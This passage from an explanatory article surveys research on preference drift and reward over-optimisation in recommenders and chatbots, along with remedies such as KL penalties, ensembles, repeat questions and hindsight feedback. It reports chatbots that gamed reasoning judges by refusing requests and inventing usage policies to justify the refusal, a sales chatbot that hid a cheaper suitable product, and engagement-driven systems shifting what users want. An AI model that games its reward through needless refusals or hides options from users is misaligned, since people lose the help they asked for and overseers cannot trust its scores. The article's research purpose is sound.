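### Experiments with real people

With real people, even a lasting change in behaviour doesn't prove that their tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended because, according to the study, the recommender had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them. Users may have had those interests before the campaign.

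Surveys that follow people over time have a similar problem. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used chatbots more intensively at the start had about twice the odds of still using them later. The chatbots may have made these people want to use them more, or those who were already keenest may have used them most from the start.

Random assignment gives better evidence. The seven-week experiment that compared X's ranked and chronological feeds also measured political opinions (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Moving to the ranked feed shifted people's opinions towards more conservative positions. Those who moved were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime. The move had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, and earlier experiments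 that turned off ranking on Meta's platforms had found no political effects.

So a feed that ranks posts largely by predicted engagement changed people's opinions. The experiment doesn't show that this change raised engagement. The ranking may have favoured posts that got clicks and shifted opinions as a side effect, much as a short-sighted optimiser would.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned some of them personal topics to discuss. According to the study, emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen that support.

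The most detailed evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. The study distinguished how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot (liking) from their urge to continue (wanting), which it measured mainly by how sad they felt when conversations ended.

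At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Sadness at parting rose over the month with every version, but more steeply with the warm ones, mostly in the final week as people were about to lose access. By the end, people who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference a month later. A month with a warm chatbot also did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

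Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. By the study's classification, liking fell for about 41% of people and wanting rose for about 68%, so 28% would show this pattern if the two changes were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

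The researchers set the chatbot's warmth themselves and kept it fixed, so the study shows that a chatbot's manner can change what people want, but not that training on approval would have the same effect. The results do suggest how such training could have that effect without anyone planning it. People found the moderately warm version most engaging, and it also increased their demand for AI companionship the most. A developer who chose that version for its ratings would also increase that demand.

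## How can drift be detected and limited?

The optimiser's score can't reveal drift, because it can rise whether or not the user is better off. Detecting drift therefore requires a measure that the system isn't optimising. The right remedy depends on what caused the drift. For example, keeping a chatbot close to its original behaviour doesn't help a user who has changed their mind about what they want. Researchers have tested only a few remedies with real users.

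### Blind comparisons and fresh judgments

The blind comparison described earlier, between the tuned summary and one with default settings, can also include a summary the reader made by hand. The reader gets as much time to adjust the four settings as the loop took, then ranks all three summaries. If the tuned summary beats the default but not the handmade one, the loop worked, but sliders would have done as well. People may recognise their own version, especially of a photograph, so it helps to wait a few days before the ranking. The three-day car study included displays that participants had designed, but it compared ratings from different groups of people instead of showing the designs side by side.

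For a larger system, developers can save versions from several points in training and have people compare each with the original. If the learned utility keeps rising while people choose the newer version only half the time, the system has drifted. Suh and colleagues' chatbot, which won 51% of its comparisons, would fail this test. About 300 comparisons give developers an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 58% from 50%.

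Detecting drift requires new human judgments of current outputs, because a reward model may fit the answers it learned from and still misjudge current ones. Waiting for complaints isn't enough. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

### Asking the same question twice

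Repeating a question shows how reliable a single answer is. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in existing data and found an annotator who had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another annotator gave two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor harm ratings of 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

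People can pass a consistency check without giving useful feedback. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, but may not be judging what the developer had in mind. Someone who rates every prompt 100 will also be perfectly consistent. Raters like the second may partly explain why the more consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

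Careless responses need a separate check. In the experiment in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), ten science articles contained hidden instructions to respond in a particular way, whatever the reader thought of the article.

Asking again after a few days makes it harder for people to repeat an answer from memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

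If someone picks their favourite 80% of the time, we would expect their answers to repeated questions to agree 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This rate doesn't show whether the answers that differed were random or the person's goal had changed. To find out, a program needs to repeat questions both within and between stages of the project.

Suppose it has ten pairs of summaries, each with a short one and a longer, more complete one. It asks a reader about every pair twice in the first week and twice a month later, swapping left and right each time. At first the reader wants brevity and picks the short summary 80% of the time. The table shows what to expect a month later if nothing has changed, if the reader now wants completeness just as strongly, or if they have stopped paying attention:

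| | Only random noise | Changed goal | Stopped paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-week answers agree with each other | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Later answers agree with each other | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| First-week answers agree with later ones | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| Short summary chosen in first week | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Short summary chosen later | 80% | 20% | 50% |

A changed goal makes answers differ mainly between the two dates and in one direction, while noise alone makes them differ just as much within a week. If the short summary wins four or fewer of the ten pairs in one later round of questions, noise is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result less than 1% of the time. A changed goal would produce it 97% of the time, but inattention would produce it 38% of the time, so the second later round is still useful for telling these two apart.

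This check takes 40 questions, which is reasonable for a paid annotator but twice as long as a summariser session. In their study of the 3D tool, Ou and colleagues proposed occasionally showing earlier results again to check whether users respond consistently. They didn't test this and noted that it would lengthen the session.

### Making room for uncertainty and second thoughts

Users don't have to invent a preference if they can answer "equal" or "I don't know". An interface should offer both options, because users who can't record a tie probably tick "I don't know" for ties as well as when they are unsure. Ou and colleagues compared six interfaces and estimated with a statistical model that, in the summary task, people who couldn't record ties ticked "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could.

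People didn't find the "I don't know" option very useful. When asked whether it helped them express their feedback more precisely, their average agreement ranged from 22 to 47 out of 100 across five of the interfaces. Their low ratings were reasonable, because the optimiser discarded those answers.

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* shows how an optimiser can learn from ties. It assumes that people answer "equal" when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold γ. If the true difference in utility is d, then

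P(equal) = Φ( (γ − d) / (√2 σ) ) − Φ( (−γ − d) / (√2 σ) ).

With √2 σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, people call two equally good summaries equal 38% of the time. The share falls to 24% when one is better by 1 and to 6% when it is better by 2. An "equal" answer is therefore evidence that the utilities are close, and the optimiser can avoid pairs that the user probably can't tell apart.

In the study's experiments, this method clearly beat existing ones when 10–20% of the answers were ties. The researchers also used it to tune a food-extrusion process in a laboratory, which shows that it is practical but not how much the ties helped. The model has no separate "I don't know" answer, so it would treat someone torn between a better-spiced toast and a crustier one as if they found the two about equally good.

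*Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2020) suggested letting people answer "I do not know" and steering the search away from regions where their answers are inconsistent. This would save effort if the options there were dull, but a reader torn between accuracy and liveliness may also answer inconsistently, and would then see fewer examples of the trade-off they most need to think about.

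Ou and colleagues also proposed a timeline of saved results, which is untested too. An artist could compare a new model with an earlier favourite and go back to the favourite if the search got worse, which might make them less afraid of losing a good version.

If the user's goal has changed, the optimiser can give old feedback less weight. In the earlier example, the artist wanted to remove 80% of the polygons for six rounds, then 50% for two. If each round counts half as much as the one after it, the optimiser's suggestion falls from 72.5% to about 57%, and the artist's rating of it rises from 2.75 to nearly 4.8.

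Discounting also reduces the weight of good evidence. With these weights, the optimiser's estimate never uses more than the equivalent of three rounds, however long the session, so when the goal hasn't changed, noise affects the estimate more than it would without discounting. Discounting therefore works best after a repeat-question check has found a change. The closest test with human data is Ji and Chen's training method, which compared only scores given within the same five seconds.

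### Penalties for moving away from a trusted model

The usual protection against over-optimisation in chatbots is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the trusted starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the program compares how likely π and π₀ are to write each word. A reply loses points if π is much more likely to write it than π₀ is.

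The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. We can apply this to the program that writes accurate, vague and sensational summaries, whose learned utility overvalues excitement:

| Penalty strength, β | Sensational summaries | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
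| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A strong penalty prevents harm but also prevents most of the improvement, while a weak one lets sensational summaries dominate. Of the values shown, 0.1 is best, but developers can't tell this from the score, which keeps rising to the bottom of the table. They need new human judgments of acceptability to choose β. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without fixing the proxy.

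The penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward prevents this failure.

Another solution, from *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), is to measure distance with Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. Rényi divergence gives more weight to replies that have become far more common. If a one-in-a-million reply grows to 1% of the output, one version of Rényi divergence is about 4.6, while KL divergence is 0.08. The paper proves that limiting this divergence rules out unbounded gains from such errors for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This is a theoretical guarantee about scores, so it doesn't show that people will prefer the replies.

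Developers can also update the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested "reference resets", which periodically replace π₀ with the current model. In its experiments, resets worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start or weakening it gradually. But if the model has drifted before a reset, the penalty will then keep it close to the drifted version.

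### Ensembles, early stopping and new labels

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply. One cautious rule takes their average score and subtracts the standard deviation. Suppose three models score an accurate summary 6, 6 and 6, and a sensational one 9, 8 and 2. The sensational summary has the higher average, but its adjusted score is only 3.2, compared with 6 for the accurate one. If all three models overrate excitement and score the sensational summary 9, 8 and 9, its adjusted score rises to 8.2 and it ranks above the accurate one.

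Shared errors are a problem in practice too. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles hold up better under optimisation if the differences between their members begin in the first stage of training rather than the last. But even in these ensembles, all the members make some of the same mistakes.

Early stopping means saving versions of a model during training and keeping the one that does best on a separate measure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows both why this helps and how it can fail. The researchers used a large language model as the "gold" judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained chatbots to score well with the smaller judges.

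When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, the chatbots' training scores kept rising while their gold scores eventually fell. A developer who watched the gold score could have stopped training in time. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because they had found it didn't improve performance.

When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores stayed high because the chatbots had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rewarded this even though its instructions included a rule meant to prevent such tricks. The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred one of these small chatbots to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing test.

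Early stopping on the gold score would not have caught this. A person who had asked for a story would probably have noticed that they didn't get one, which is a good reason to have people judge at least some of the saved versions.

New human labels on current outputs can also repair the reward model, though the study that measured the benefit of repeated retraining took its labels from a gold model instead of people. Choosing carefully which outputs to label may not help much. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which picking the examples with the most uncertain ensemble predictions worked no better than picking at random.

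### Asking after the consequences are known

These methods help little if people sincerely approve of bad advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed feedback until the person giving it knew how the advice had turned out. Because waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes dangerous, they had a language model simulate the consequences.

In the main experiment, a simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. After talking to chatbots from two shops and deciding what to buy, the customer picks the chatbot that gave better service. Customers make this choice straight away in ordinary training, but in hindsight training they first learn whether the product they bought has the feature.

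Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its "true utility". This was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

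They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with about half using each:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart until they knew the outcome. A company that asked for ratings at the end of each chat would have found no reason to prefer the better chatbot. OpenAI similarly relied partly on users' immediate reactions before its GPT-4o update.

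This is some of the strongest evidence for any remedy, because it comes from real people and measures more than their approval. But the shopping was make-believe, the researchers assigned the requirements, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. Language models also supplied all the training feedback. In a separate check, the simulated customer's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios. Ten scenarios are too few, however, to rule out a true match rate of 75%.

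The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. When a smaller model simulated the outcomes less accurately, true utility was still 0.12. It matters more that the chatbot's claims can't influence the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

The chatbot can still gain by hiding alternatives, because the customer learns only about the product they bought. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and was happy, with a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81. Telling customers about every product would remove this incentive.

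A simulation for the seventy-year-old asking about the drug would need to include the trial's finding about age. Hindsight is also less useful when advice changes what people want. If a chatbot has turned someone into a conspiracy theorist, that person may later be grateful for the conversation.

### Controls for users

Users can also correct a system directly instead of leaving the platform to interpret their clicks or survey answers. On the social network Bluesky, people can build and share their own feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of these feeds are available, some with tens of thousands of users. These figures show that some users want this control, but they don't measure what share of users ever choose such a feed.

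*Beyond Centralization* (2026) observed a recommender for 53 days. Users could switch between standard recommendations and more diverse ones. They clicked on 65% of standard recommendations and 62% of diverse ones, and rated their satisfaction 3.93 out of 5. The study concludes that diversity works best as an option. But click rate is a weak test of that, since someone may choose a diverse feed to look around.

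*CTRL-Rec* (2025) let users of the film site Letterboxd describe what they wanted in ordinary language. They spent eight minutes with this system and eight with a comparison system. They found the language version more satisfying and easier to control, and they had already seen only 5% of the films it recommended, compared with 15% for the other system. But the share of films they marked as interesting did not differ significantly (16% and 14%). The controls clearly improved the experience and removed some useless suggestions, but it's less clear that they led to better film recommendations.

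In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had seven people try a set of controls for Bluesky feeds, then had ten others compare three expanded versions. People used broad controls to set a direction, buttons on individual posts to refine it, and filters to remove things. Their experience depended more on whether they could check and correct what a control had done than on how many controls they had.

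Controls also work only if people know what to change. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) notes that someone may feel a feed is wrong without knowing which setting to adjust. The reader of the drug-trial summary has a harder problem, because nothing seems wrong and they don't know there is an age limit to ask for.
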